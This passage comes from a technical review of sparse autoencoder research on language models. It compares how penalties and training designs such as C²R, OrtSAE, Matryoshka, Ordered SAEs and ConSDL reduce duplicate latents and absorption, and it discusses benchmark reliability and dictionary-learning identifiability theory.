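| C²R, $\lambda = 5$ | 0.963 | 0.099 | 0.059 |
| C²R, $\lambda = 10$ | 0.952 | 0.078 | 0.043 |
| C²R without the nearest-neighbour rule | 0.944 | 0.566 | 0.026 |
| C²R without the cosine gate | 0.844 | 0.433 | 0.052 |

Jin and colleagues chose $\lambda = 5$ as the strongest setting that did not harm reconstruction. Doubling it to 10 reduced absorption slightly more but lowered the KL score by 0.011. The doubled penalty still trailed Matryoshka on both measures, with absorption above Matryoshka's average of 0.036 and a KL score below its 0.960.

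At $\lambda = 0.5$, the cosine was already 36% below the baseline, but absorption had dropped by only 13%. Much of the early reduction in cosine must therefore come from overlaps that the spelling test does not detect or that do not involve absorption.

Removing either the nearest-neighbour rule or the gate kept absorption low but damaged the dictionary. The KL score fell, sharply without the gate, and the average cosine rose well above that of an SAE with no penalty. Jin and colleagues conclude that an unselective penalty merges latents too aggressively. Without the nearest-neighbour rule, small positive cosines with thousands of unrelated latents add up, so the penalty acts on latents that share nothing. Removing the gate makes the penalty apply to every latent, regardless of overlap.

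The ungated version may also have a higher cosine because, in the formula, only the gate pushes directions apart. Both changes may also make the penalty stronger overall, and Jin and colleagues do not report lowering $\lambda$ to compensate. The experiment therefore shows that the safeguards matter at this strength, but not exactly how much of the harm comes from poor targeting and how much from too strong a penalty.

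The interpretability score can also be misleading, because latents can be easy to describe even in a dictionary that has lost much of what the model represents. The ungated version had the worst reconstruction in the table but the highest interpretability, at 0.987 compared with 0.924 for the full method.

### Dead latents and rare features

A penalty can remove an overlap between two latents by leaving one of them inactive. Jin and colleagues found that 4.61% of OrtSAE's latents were dead, compared with 0.90% for C²R and 0.06% for BatchTopK. In a dictionary of 65,536 latents, that is about 3,000, 590 and 40 dead latents. A dead latent is as useless as a surplus copy, so OrtSAE loses some of the capacity that separating latents was meant to free.

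The dead latents may also help explain OrtSAE's unmatched latents. A dead latent doesn't have to point towards anything in the data, so it could easily lack a close match in another SAE. If the OrtSAE trained by Korznikov and colleagues had a similar share of dead latents, and the count included them, they could make up about half of the 9%.

C²R's lower rate fits the argument for scaling the push by activation, which spares pairs in which both latents are weak. It doesn't prove that rare features are safe, since a latent can survive with a distorted direction. In the letter-frequency test discussed earlier, absorption was below 0.1 for the rare letters Q, J and X, but that doesn't prove it either.

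### Adding C²R to other SAEs

C²R also works with SAEs other than BatchTopK. When Jin and colleagues added it to a TopK SAE, absorption fell from 0.268 to 0.075 and the cosine from 0.331 to 0.100, with no loss in the KL score. In AbsTopK, an SAE whose activations can be negative, it cut absorption from 0.141 to 0.085.

Jin and colleagues also combined it with OrtSAE. The cosine fell from 0.105 to 0.066, below the level of random directions, which is possible because a penalty can spread directions more evenly than chance. Absorption fell only from 0.061 to 0.052. They call the two methods complementary, but a change this small in a single run is well within the variation between seeds, so the second penalty may not reduce absorption at all.

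### Intervention tasks

If the penalties produce cleaner latents, switching latents off should have more precise effects. Both groups tested this with two tasks from SAEBench. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that relies on a misleading cue, such as gender when identifying a person's profession. The task then measures how much of the bias disappears when the researcher switches off the latents most associated with the cue. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the latents for one category and checks whether only the classifier for that category gets worse.

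Matryoshka scored highest on both tasks, SCR and TPP. In the tests by Jin and colleagues, Matryoshka scored 0.117 on SCR, C²R 0.105, OrtSAE 0.086 and BatchTopK 0.035. On TPP, Matryoshka scored 0.037 and C²R 0.023, while OrtSAE and BatchTopK stayed below 0.01. Korznikov and colleagues found the same order for the three methods they tested. On Llama, for example, SCR was 0.191 for Matryoshka, 0.151 for OrtSAE and 0.103 for BatchTopK.

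Chanin (2026) audited the benchmark in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and concluded that these scores deserve little weight. Chanin ran each test five times on one unchanged SAE to measure how much the score varied by itself. To count as real, a difference between two single scores had to be at least 0.031 on SCR when the test switched off ten latents, and 0.083 on TPP when it switched off 50. By that standard, the SCR gains over BatchTopK are large enough, but most of the SCR gaps between OrtSAE, C²R and Matryoshka on Gemma's layer 12 are too small, as are all the differences on TPP.

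Two of the tests have problems besides noise. On artificial data, a perfect dictionary scored lower on the SCR test than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. TPP scores at the usual setting did not correlate with how well the dictionary matched the known features. Chanin recommends avoiding both tests, which weakens the evidence for Matryoshka's lead as much as the evidence for gains from the penalties. The audit did not cover the absorption test, because that test is meant to diagnose one specific failure, not to measure overall quality.

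OrtSAE showed no clear benefit on two other tasks. Korznikov and colleagues found that it performed about as well as BatchTopK and Matryoshka when a classifier had to identify a concept from a few latents, and when researchers edited one fact about an entity without disturbing others. The near-random SAEs also did well on both tasks, so similar scores are not enough to tell whether the latents improved.

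### Were there duplicates to remove?

Neither group reports the share of latents that are nearly identical to another latent, such as those with a nearest-neighbour cosine above 0.9. Korznikov and colleagues do plot the whole distribution of these cosines at an L0 of 70, and OrtSAE's values are generally lower.

The averages only loosely limit how many latents have a near-duplicate. If no nearest-neighbour cosine is negative, BatchTopK's average of 0.3325 means that at most 37% of its latents have one above 0.9. The limit is 11.5% for OrtSAE and 11% for C²R. The true shares could be close to zero in all three. The earlier counts showed almost no near-identical pairs in ordinary TopK SAEs, so most of the drop from 0.33 to 0.10 probably comes from reduced overlap between moderately similar latents.

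The average cosine over all latents can also miss copies among the latents that contribute most to the activation. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined hundreds of SAEs and found that the latents with the largest shares of total activation were the most redundant. The ten most frequently active latents alone supplied a median of 7.8% of the activation on an input. In a dictionary of 65,536 latents, ten latents barely affect the average cosine, even if all ten have copies.

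Even a count of latent pairs with cosine similarity above 0.9 would miss duplicates that fire together but whose directions a penalty has pushed to a right angle, as in the earlier worked example. Finding such pairs requires comparing activations as well as directions, for example with the activation similarity that Suvorikova and colleagues define.

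## Can other training designs prevent duplicates?

OrtSAE and C²R both penalize pairs of latents with similar directions. Other designs change the training task. Most of these target absorption, combined features or disagreement between runs, and few of their papers report duplicate counts, so part of the answer has to come from calculation.

### Prefixes that reconstruct alone

A Matryoshka SAE reconstructs each input several times, using a larger part of the dictionary each time. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, choose a series of nested sizes $\mathcal{M}$ and add up the errors:

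$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell\in\mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{\ell}\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_{\ell}$ is the reconstruction from only the first $\ell$ latents, called a prefix. The full loss also includes the usual auxiliary loss. Unlike in an ordinary SAE, the order of the latents matters, because early latents contribute to every reconstruction term and the last ones contribute to only one.

Nabeshima's write-up *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* illustrates the purpose of this design with a small language model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an ordinary SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent often didn't fire on "Lily", because a separate latent had absorbed that name.

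Let $g$ be the direction for female words and $h$ the direction for "Lily", both at strength 1 and perpendicular, so that a "Lily" token is $g + h$. Suppose that the general latent is in the prefix and the "Lily" latent is not. If the "Lily" latent takes over a share $\alpha$ of the general feature, the whole dictionary can still reconstruct the token exactly. The prefix produces only $(1-\alpha)g$, and its squared error is

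$$\lVert g + h - (1-\alpha)g\rVert_2^2 = 1 + \alpha^2$$

The error is 1 without absorption and 2 with complete absorption, so the loss rises if the general latent doesn't fire on "Lily" and a later latent represents it instead.

Nabeshima's results fit this account. In a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents, one latent's activations had a correlation of 0.98 with those of the original female-words latent. The closest latent in an ordinary SAE of the same size fired only on variants of "she". In toy data with a tree of known features, Bussmann and colleagues found that parent latents in an ordinary SAE stopped firing when their children fired, while those in a Matryoshka SAE kept firing.

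The same loss can merge duplicates. In the example used throughout, a feature has strength 4 on inputs A and B, and all the arrangements had a reconstruction loss of zero. If only the first latent of the pair is in the prefix, the prefix errors differ:

| Arrangement | Prefix error on A | Prefix error on B | Error of the whole dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent, in the prefix | 0 | 0 | 0 |
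| Co-firing duplicates | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Context-split duplicates | 0 | 16 | 0 |

For the co-firing pair, the sum of the losses is lowest when the first latent fires at 4 and the second at 0, which is a merge. Neither L1 nor OrtSAE's penalty favors merging exact copies. The losses also favor merging the context-split pair, but as with OrtSAE and C²R, the first latent can take over on B only if it already sometimes fires there.

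All of this depends on a prefix boundary between the two latents. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) trained Matryoshka SAEs with prefixes of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. Three quarters of the latents appear only in the largest prefix, and two randomly chosen latents have a 60% chance of having no boundary between them. For such a pair, the Matryoshka loss behaves like an ordinary reconstruction loss.

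Random prefixes vary where the boundaries fall, but Nabeshima points out that a boundary seldom falls between any given pair of neighbouring latents. The random-prefix version also sorts the latents by their squared activations at every batch. Two co-firing duplicates with equal shares have equal squared activations, so the sorting would put them side by side, where a boundary is least likely to separate them. An uneven pair would sit further apart and should merge more easily.

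*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* also notes that latents within a prefix can remain redundant. Its method trains a Matryoshka SAE repeatedly. After each cycle, it selects the smallest set of early latents that accounts for 90% of the early latents' total estimated effect on the language model's loss, and carries only their encoder directions into the next cycle. After seven cycles on Gemma-2-2B, 197 latents had persisted. However, the method estimates each latent's effect separately, so two copies of an important latent could both survive.

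Keeping general latents active can also worsen reconstruction, because it uses an active latent that absorption would save. At the same L0, Nabeshima's Matryoshka SAEs often reconstructed about as well as ordinary SAEs 0.4 times their size. Training took 1.5 times as long.

### Feature hedging

In the "Lily" example, the prefix has an error of 1 even without absorption, because it has no latent for $h$. Mixing some of $h$ into the general latent can reduce the prefix's average error. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso call this mixing feature hedging. It occurs when an SAE is too narrow to have a separate latent for each of two correlated features, and a short prefix is in effect a very narrow SAE.

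They demonstrated it with a single latent and two perpendicular features. The general feature occurred on 25% of inputs, and the specific one on a fifth of those. The trained latent's cosine with the specific feature was about a quarter of its cosine with the general one, in both encoder and decoder. A calculation gives nearly the same answer. If $\varphi$ is the angle between the latent and the general feature, the squared error is lowest when

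$$\tan 2\varphi = \frac{2\,p_{gh}}{p_g}$$

where $p_{gh} = 0.05$ is the frequency of both features together and $p_g = 0.20$ that of the general feature alone. This gives an angle of 13° and a ratio of 0.24. The average squared error falls from 0.050 to 0.038, so the reconstruction loss rewards the mixture.

Hedging doesn't require a strict hierarchy between features. When features tended not to occur together, the latent acquired a negative component of the missing feature, and a stronger L1 penalty did not help. When features tended to occur together but could also occur apart, a strong L1 penalty removed the hedging.

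To measure hedging in language-model SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside an unchanged copy. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's direction should shift along the new one's. They measured this shift and subtracted the shift expected along random directions. On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it did not reach zero even at 65,536. In one case, adding a latent for style-sheet scripts in web pages removed part of that content from an older latent for "rel", an attribute used in style-sheet links.

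Training a smaller dictionary is therefore a poor way to avoid duplicates. Duplicates probably also make hedging worse, because they leave fewer latents for distinct features.

Hedging adds some of $h$ to the general latent's encoder row and absorption subtracts some, so Chanin and colleagues tried to cancel one with the other by giving shorter prefixes less weight. In a toy model with one parent, three children and a prefix of one latent, a prefix weight of 0.25 gave a nearly perfect dictionary. On Gemma-2-2B, they trained ten seeds per setting and multiplied the weight by a constant factor at each step towards the shortest prefix. A factor of about 0.75 gave better results on probing, feature splitting and TPP than both ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs. SCR scores were better at higher factors, though the later audit of these benchmarks leaves little reason to trust either TPP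 or SCR. A single set of weights also cannot balance hedging against absorption for every pair of features.

### A strict order of latents

Ordered SAEs take the Matryoshka idea to its limit by letting a prefix end after any latent. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, use the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{m} p(\ell)\,\lVert x - \hat{x}_\ell\rVert_2^2$$

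where $p(\ell)$ is the weight of the prefix of length $\ell$. Some prefix now separates any two duplicates. If they are neighbours, however, only one term of the sum does so, and its weight may be tiny.

Their theorem says that any global minimum of this loss recovers the true features in the right order. It assumes that:

- every input is an exact sum of at most $k$ true features, with non-negative strengths;
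- the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features;
- any $2k$ of the true directions are linearly independent (a "spark" above $2k$);
- the features are numbered from most to least frequent.

These conditions leave little room for duplicates even without ordering. Two true features with the same direction would violate the independence condition, and an SAE with one latent per feature has no spare latents to hold copies. The theorem adds a way to choose one of the $m!$ equivalent labellings, which is a different problem from redundancy. For example, two runs could have latents in exactly the same order even if both learned copies of one direction at positions 3 and 4.

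The theorem also depends on an unstated assumption about feature strength. Suppose two perpendicular features never occur together, and one occurs on 50% of inputs at strength 1 while the other occurs on 20% at strength 3. The one-latent prefix has an average error of $0.2 \times 9 = 1.8$ if the first latent represents the more frequent feature, but only $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$ if it represents the rarer one. Minimizing the loss therefore puts the rarer feature first, contrary to the theorem. This doesn't happen in the toy data because all the features have the same distribution of strengths.

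In those data, which had 100 features in 80 dimensions and five active per input, the average cosine between matched latents and true features was 0.81 for Ordered SAEs, 0.50 for Matryoshka SAEs with fixed prefixes and 0.48 for ordinary SAEs. The results on language models were less favourable. On Gemma-2-2B, with 4,096 latents, Ordered SAEs had a more reproducible order than Matryoshka SAEs but lower average agreement between seeds. They beat Matryoshka SAEs with random prefixes only on the early latents, up to a point between latents 1,024 and 2,048.

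Wang and colleagues suspect that later latents receive less training, and on Pythia-70M these latents kept much of their initial order. If so, training would put little pressure on a duplicate near the end of the dictionary to merge. Ordering favours merging in principle, but the experiments measured agreement and order, so they don't show how often duplicates merge.

### Penalizing shared parts

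Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, penalizes latents that are easy to build from parts shared with others. The method trains a meta-SAE on the main SAE's decoder directions, like the one Leask and colleagues used for measurement, but here the result feeds back into training. If $\hat d_i$ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of $d_i$, the penalty on latent $i$ is

$$p_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert d_i - \hat d_i\rVert_2^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

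The penalty is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and falls as the error grows. Training alternates between ten steps on the main SAE, with the meta-SAE frozen, and five steps on the meta-SAE.

OrtSAE's pairwise cosine penalty on each of the nine coloured-shape latents is 0.25 out of a maximum of 1, while a meta-SAE that has found their six shared parts gives each the full penalty of 1. For a lone pair of duplicates, OrtSAE's penalty can be the larger one. It is at its maximum, but Levinson's meta-SAE has only 1,800 latents for 20,480 directions and may have no latent available for a part that only two directions share.

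The penalty also cannot separate exact copies. They have the same meta-reconstruction, so the gradient moves them in the same direction and they remain identical. It does push apart near copies on opposite sides of a meta-latent, because their errors point in opposite directions. The penalty does not depend on activations, so it does not directly reward merging copies.

Levinson tested nine settings on layer 20 of GPT-2 large. The best setting lowered the average correlation between latents' firing by 7.5% relative to an SAE without the penalty, but its reconstruction error was 9.3% higher. The SAE with the penalty raised the language model's loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for the one without it. At the strongest penalty weight, the firing correlation rose.

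The 7.5% reduction may overstate the penalty's effect. Four other SAEs without the penalty had an average correlation of about 0.00215, compared with 0.00227 for the baseline. The penalized SAE's average correlation works out to 0.00210, only about 2% below those four. If Levinson measured all of them the same way, most of the apparent improvement comes from an unusually high baseline.

An automated interpretability score, which runs from −1 to 1 with 0 as chance, rose from 0.230 to 0.248. On Gemma 2 9B the gain was 8.6%, measured on about 1,000 latents in SAEs that had not fully converged. In two individual examples, however, most of the new latents scored lower than the one they replaced. A latent for the word "too", which scored 0.727, became one for the sense "excessively" (0.681) and one for "also" (0.174). A latent for "let", which scored 0.641, became three that scored 0.646, 0.273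 and 0.497. The new latents are more selective and may reveal real differences in meaning, but this is closer to splitting latents than to removing duplicates.

### Training on corrupted inputs

Pan and colleagues use dropout, which sets randomly chosen entries of the activation vector to zero. The SAE then has to reconstruct the original vector from the damaged one. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \beta\,\lVert x - \hat{x}_{\text{noisy}}\rVert_2^2$$

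plus an auxiliary term, where $\hat{x}_{\text{noisy}}$ is the reconstruction from the damaged input and $\beta$ sets the weight of the denoising task.

Based on a calculation from the earlier examples, this should work against context-split duplicates. Their encoder rows were $d - b$ and $d - a$, so on input A the latent meant for B has a pre-activation of exactly zero. Random damage pushes that value above zero about half the time, which makes the latent fire in the wrong context. A single latent with the row $d$ avoids this error.

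However, the new loss does not push co-firing duplicates to merge. Two copies with the row $d/2$ receive the same damaged input, so their sum always equals the output of one latent with the row $d$.

The dropout applies to the input. If it applied to the latents instead, it would favour copies, because splitting a feature between latents lowers the expected error. For example, if each latent is dropped with probability 0.1, a feature of strength 4 has an expected squared error of 1.6 when one latent represents it and 0.88 when two share it equally.

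Pan and colleagues plot the share of latents that remains after deduplication, with and without dropout. Their baseline has 85% unique latents, but they give no figure for the change. They report gains on three related measures: how many directions from a reference collection the SAE covers, how varied the latents' written explanations are, and how evenly the latents spread over the available dimensions. They also say in the abstract that the latents become more interpretable, but in the poster they say only that interpretability does not get worse. These results support greater diversity in a broad sense, but they don't show whether near-identical decoder directions became rarer.

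*Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) takes a related approach to absorption, which it attributes to features that occur together.

### Replacing the encoder

ConSDL, the sparse-coding method in *Beyond SAEs*, has no encoder. For each input it searches for the non-negative activations $z$ that minimize

$$\tfrac12\lVert x - W_{\text{dec}}z - b_{\text{dec}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

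The search takes 30 steps. A short refitting stage then adjusts the active latents without the L1 term, because L1 makes their activations too small. Finally, the method updates the decoder while holding the activations fixed.

Without encoder rows, nothing can make one of two identical directions fire in context A and the other in context B. Both get the same gradient at every step of the search, so if they start with equal activations, they end with equal activations. Exact copies must therefore fire together, which ConSDL's similarity penalty can detect. Near copies that lean towards different contexts may still fire separately, so the penalty may miss them.

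For an active latent whose most similar active neighbour has a cosine $s$ above the margin $\mu$, the penalty is

$$-\log\left[1 - \frac{1}{1+\delta}\left(\frac{s-\mu}{1-\mu}\right)^2\right]$$

where the small constant $\delta$ keeps the value finite. The logarithm addresses a weakness of OrtSAE, whose push fades as two directions converge. With a margin of zero and a negligible $\delta$, the push at an angle $\theta$ is $2\cot\theta$. It rises from 4.1 at a cosine of 0.9 to 14 at 0.99, while OrtSAE's falls from 0.78 to 0.28. Exact copies still get no push. ConSDL thus separates near copies and does not merge them.

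The latents that replace duplicates can look like the result of feature splitting. In a comparison on CLIP, a model of images and text, five ConSDL latents each had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with one "beer bottle" latent from an ordinary SAE. The five responded to narrower things, such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses, and had cosine similarities of about 0.5 with one another.

ConSDL is also slower than BatchTopK. With 12,288 latents on Pythia-160M, training took 10.45 microseconds per token, compared with 1.40 for BatchTopK. Computing activations after training took 8.22 microseconds, compared with 0.24.

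### How duplicates inflate consistency scores

The main aim of ConSDL is to make different runs learn the same dictionary. To score this, the researchers match the latents of two runs one to one and average the cosines between matched decoder directions. They then removed parts of the method, retuned the sparsity penalty to keep L0 near 128, and trained three seeds of each version with 12,288 latents:

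| Model | Version | Consistency | Duplicates | Dead latents | Usable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Sparse coding only | 0.84 | 9,270 | 0 | 0.25 |
| CLIP | With refitting | 0.85 | 5,564 | 0 | 0.55 |
| CLIP | With similarity penalty | 0.70 | 56 | 0 | 1.00 |
| CLIP | Full ConSDL | 0.78 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Pythia-160M | Sparse coding only | 0.29 | 2,144 | 9,767 | 0.03 |
| Pythia-160M | With refitting | 0.84 | 3,191 | 0 | 0.74 |
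| Pythia-160M | With similarity penalty | 0.30 | 239 | 8,652 | 0.28 |
| Pythia-160M | Full ConSDL | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Without the similarity penalty, the refitted version had thousands of duplicates but a higher consistency score than full ConSDL on both models. Duplicates can raise the score. For example, suppose two runs each learn 200 latents. They share 100 directions, and their other latents match with a cosine of only 0.3, so the score is 0.65. If those other latents all became copies of the shared directions, the score would rise to 1, but each dictionary would contain half as many distinct directions.

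To test this explanation, the researchers removed duplicates at a cosine threshold of 0.6, which eliminated 41% of the latents on CLIP and 29% on Pythia, and recalculated the scores. Consistency fell from 0.85 to 0.78 on CLIP and from 0.84 to 0.79 on Pythia. Full ConSDL scored 0.78 and 0.81, so the version with duplicates lost its apparent advantage. At higher thresholds, fewer latents counted as duplicates and the scores moved back towards their original values, so the size of the correction depends on the threshold.

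The researchers therefore report consistency together with the usable fraction:

$$1 - \frac{N_{\text{dead}} + \bar N_{\text{dup}}}{m}$$

Here $\bar N_{\text{dup}}$ is the average number of duplicates at similarity thresholds of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. A group counts only if every pair in it exceeds the threshold, which prevents a chain of moderately similar latents from becoming one large group. Dead latents are counted separately.

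The measure is deliberately strict. It counts every member of a group as unusable, even the one the dictionary needs, so a dictionary made entirely of pairs of exact duplicates would score 0 even though half its latents would suffice. The lower thresholds also include many partial overlaps that earlier counts at 0.9 exclude.

Across four models with nine settings each, the average usable fraction was 1.00 for ConSDL and for BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, and 0.99 for TopK SAEs. The similarity penalty therefore mostly fixes a problem caused by replacing the encoder with sparse coding. ConSDL did better than these SAEs on consistency, scoring 0.84 compared with 0.73 for TopK, 0.68 for BatchTopK and 0.53 for Matryoshka.

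## Does removing duplicates recover the true features?

Removing duplicates makes a dictionary less ambiguous, but the remaining directions can still be mixtures of the true features, and training can reach the same mixtures in every run. Most of the relevant theory comes from dictionary learning, an older field that studies when the full set of directions can be inferred from data points that each combine only a few of them.

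### Why copies rule out a unique code

An input's code is the list of latent activations it produces. If two latents have the same decoder direction, the codes (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all produce the same output, so we can't tell from the output which code is right.

*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) uses a condition that excludes duplicate directions. If every code has at most $k$ active latents, the condition is that the dictionary maps no vector with at most $2k$ non-zero entries to zero, except zero itself. The difference between two codes with the same output would be such a vector, so each output has only one code. This is the "spark" condition from the theorem on Ordered SAEs. Two equal directions violate it even at $k = 1$, because the dictionary maps $(1, -1)$ to zero.

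Real dictionaries contain near copies, so graded measures are more useful. Mutual coherence is the largest absolute cosine between any two directions:

$$\mu(D) = \max_{i\neq j}\,|d_i\cdot d_j|$$

The restricted isometry property (RIP) applies to groups of latents. A dictionary has it at level $\delta$ if

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

for every vector $z$ with at most $2k$ non-zero entries, which means that the output is about as long as the code. For two latents with cosine $c$, the vector $(1, -1)$ has squared length 2 and its output has squared length $2 - 2c$, so $\delta$ must be at least $c$. Exact copies force $\delta$ up to 1, and uniqueness requires it to be lower. Both measures also treat opposite directions as copies, although an ordinary SAE needs such pairs.

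A dictionary can fail these tests without any duplicates. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) gives an example with four directions in a plane: $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$, and the mixtures $(1, \kappa)$ and $(\kappa, 1)$, rescaled to length 1. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the closest pair has a cosine of 0.89, so counting duplicates at the usual threshold of 0.9 finds none. But a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable activations, because the vector $(1, 1)$ has two codes with two active latents each. Either the first two latents fire at 1, or the last two fire at 0.745.

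### A condition that training can check

Checking the RIP for every group of latents is infeasible in a large dictionary, so Nelson and colleagues check only groups that occur in the data. They take two inputs, combine their active latents into one set $S$, and require the inequality to hold for vectors supported on $S$. They call this the approximate RIP. Combining two inputs lets the check include context-split duplicates, which never fire on the same input but can both appear in $S$.

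Their theorem compares two SAEs trained on the same data, and assumes that in both:

- the approximate RIP holds at some level $\delta$ below 1;
- active sets vary enough that each latent is sometimes the only one two inputs share, and any two latents sometimes occur in active sets with no overlap;
- the activations within each active set vary in all $k$ dimensions;
- inputs are bounded, the reconstruction error never exceeds a small $\epsilon$, and the activations are the best possible for the latents that are active.

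The two dictionaries then nearly agree, apart from the order and signs of their latents. Matched directions differ by at most

$$2\left(1 + \frac{2}{\alpha(\delta)}\right)\frac{2\sqrt{k}\,\epsilon}{\zeta\sqrt{1-\delta}}, \qquad \alpha(\delta) = \sqrt{1-\left(\frac{2\delta}{1+\delta}\right)^2}$$

where $\zeta$ measures how varied the activations are. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the sharing fraction.) A similar bound covers the codes, and both bounds fall to zero with $\epsilon$. As $\delta$ approaches 1, $\alpha(\delta)$ approaches zero and the guarantee disappears.

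The proof first pairs each active set in one SAE with an active set in the other that spans nearly the same space. If two active sets share exactly one latent, their partners also share exactly one, and the proof matches these two latents. While formalising the argument in the proof checker Lean, Nelson and colleagues found that their original assumption about varied activations was too weak and replaced it.

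The theorem holds only for very small errors. For inputs of length 1 and $k = 40$, a calculation from its conditions gives a maximum $\epsilon$ below 0.007, even with the most favourable values of the other constants. The TopK SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M had a mean squared error of 0.166, or a typical error of about 0.4. The theorem explains why low overlap and good reconstruction should help, but its guarantee doesn't cover SAEs with errors that large.

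To lower the overlap, they add a regulariser to the loss:

$$\mathcal{R}(S) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(G_S^2)}{|S|} - 1 = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\substack{i,j\in S\\ i\neq j}}(d_i\cdot d_j)^2$$

Here $G_S$ is the table of dot products between the directions in $S$. The second form, which follows from a short calculation, shows that the regulariser is an orthogonality penalty on all pairs in a small group. Like OrtSAE's penalty, it does not push exact copies apart. To save computation, training uses a single input to choose $S$, taking the $2k$ latents with the largest values before TopK. This shortcut could miss context-split duplicates because the inactive copy can have a value of zero, as in the earlier example.

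Nelson and colleagues tested it on SAEs with 4,096 latents whose activations could be negative. Dictionary agreement is the average absolute cosine between matched directions in two runs, and code agreement is the overlap between their active latents, from 0 to 1:

| Data | Regulariser | $\mathcal{R}(S)$ | Dictionary agreement | Code agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, clustered directions | no | 0.229 | 0.804 | 0.393 |
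| Synthetic, clustered directions | yes | 0.095 | 0.843 | 0.497 |
| Pythia-160M | no | 0.183 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Pythia-160M | yes | 0.114 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| DINOv2 (an image model) | no | 0.159 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
| DINOv2 (an image model) | yes | 0.130 | 0.846 | 0.585 |

The regulariser reduced overlap everywhere, but agreement between the dictionaries fell slightly on both real models, and agreement between the codes also fell on Pythia. When a standard sparse-coding algorithm computed the Pythia codes instead of the trained encoder, the regulariser raised their agreement from 0.398 to 0.472. The regulariser therefore made the codes easier to determine from the dictionary, but the trained encoder didn't benefit.

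A more powerful encoder, which refines its activations over five steps, raised both kinds of agreement above 0.99 on synthetic data with random directions. On Pythia, it had the lowest reconstruction error of all the variants but also the lowest agreement. Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimisation is the main remaining obstacle.

### How runs can agree on the wrong dictionary

Dictionaries other than the true one can also produce agreement, which makes agreement weaker evidence of truth. Absorption is an example, as can be derived from the theorem's assumptions. Suppose a specific feature $h$ never occurs without a general feature $g$, and their strengths keep a constant ratio. In the true dictionary, every input that activates the latent for $h$ also activates the latent for $g$. Any active set containing the latent for $h$ therefore overlaps every active set containing the latent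 for $g$, which violates the theorem's assumptions.

The fully absorbed dictionary has latents along $g$ and $g + h$, and each fires without the other. At equal strengths, the cosine between their directions is 0.71, which is compatible with the RIP. So the absorbed dictionary can meet the conditions that the true dictionary does not. Two runs that both learn the absorbed dictionary will agree almost perfectly, but neither will have a latent for $h$.

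Nelson and colleagues don't claim that an SAE satisfying their condition recovers the features that generated the data, or that agreement between runs extends to other data. They describe this agreement as a minimum requirement, but it is one only for the dictionary as a whole, because two runs could both learn every true feature and then fill their spare latents differently.

An experiment's design can also raise agreement between SAEs. Lim and colleagues trained all their SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the starting weights, and acknowledge that this probably made the latents easier to match. They also note that two matched latents may fire on the same inputs without playing the same causal role in the model, so interventions would be needed to establish that their roles match.

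### Learning more latents than there are features

Synthetic data make it possible to measure recovery directly, because the researcher knows the true directions. Sulam, You and Zhu (2020), in *Recovery and Generalization in Over-Realized Dictionary Learning*, used such data and found that surplus directions can help. They drew 70 random directions in 50 dimensions, which dictionary learning calls atoms, and made 300 training examples by combining three atoms at a time. They then learned dictionaries of 70 to 500 atoms and measured the distance to the truth:

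$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\;\min_{j}\;\min_{s=\pm1}\lVert d_i^{\,0} - s\,\hat d_j\rVert^2$$

where $p = 70$, $d_i^{\,0}$ is a true atom and $\hat d_j$ a learned one. The distance is zero if every true atom has an exact match, no matter what else the dictionary contains.

With exactly 70 atoms, a perfect solution exists, but training often doesn't reach it. Larger dictionaries came closer to the true atoms and had lower error on new examples. Beyond a certain size, recovery got worse again because 300 examples were too few, but more training data raised that limit. Noise gradually reduced the benefit of a larger dictionary.

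A larger dictionary starts with more random guesses, so some are more likely to begin near a true atom. This only partly explains its better recovery, because restarting training with only the successful atoms, from the same starting points, gave worse results. The surplus atoms must have helped during training in some other way, perhaps by making it easier to escape poor solutions.

Sulam and colleagues remove surplus atoms after training, in a step they call distillation. In one test they learned 100 atoms from 500 examples. Each learned atom was either very close to a true one or far from all of them, and the close ones were used much more often, so they kept the 70 most-used atoms. These recovered the true atoms better than a dictionary trained with 70 atoms from the start, though not quite as well as the full 100.

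They prove that usage identifies the right atoms under an incoherence condition. Let $\nu$ be the largest absolute cosine between a true atom and a surplus one. If the good atoms match the true ones exactly, the atom that best fits an example is always a good one, provided that

$$k \le \frac{1 + \mu(D_0)}{\mu(D_0) + \nu}$$

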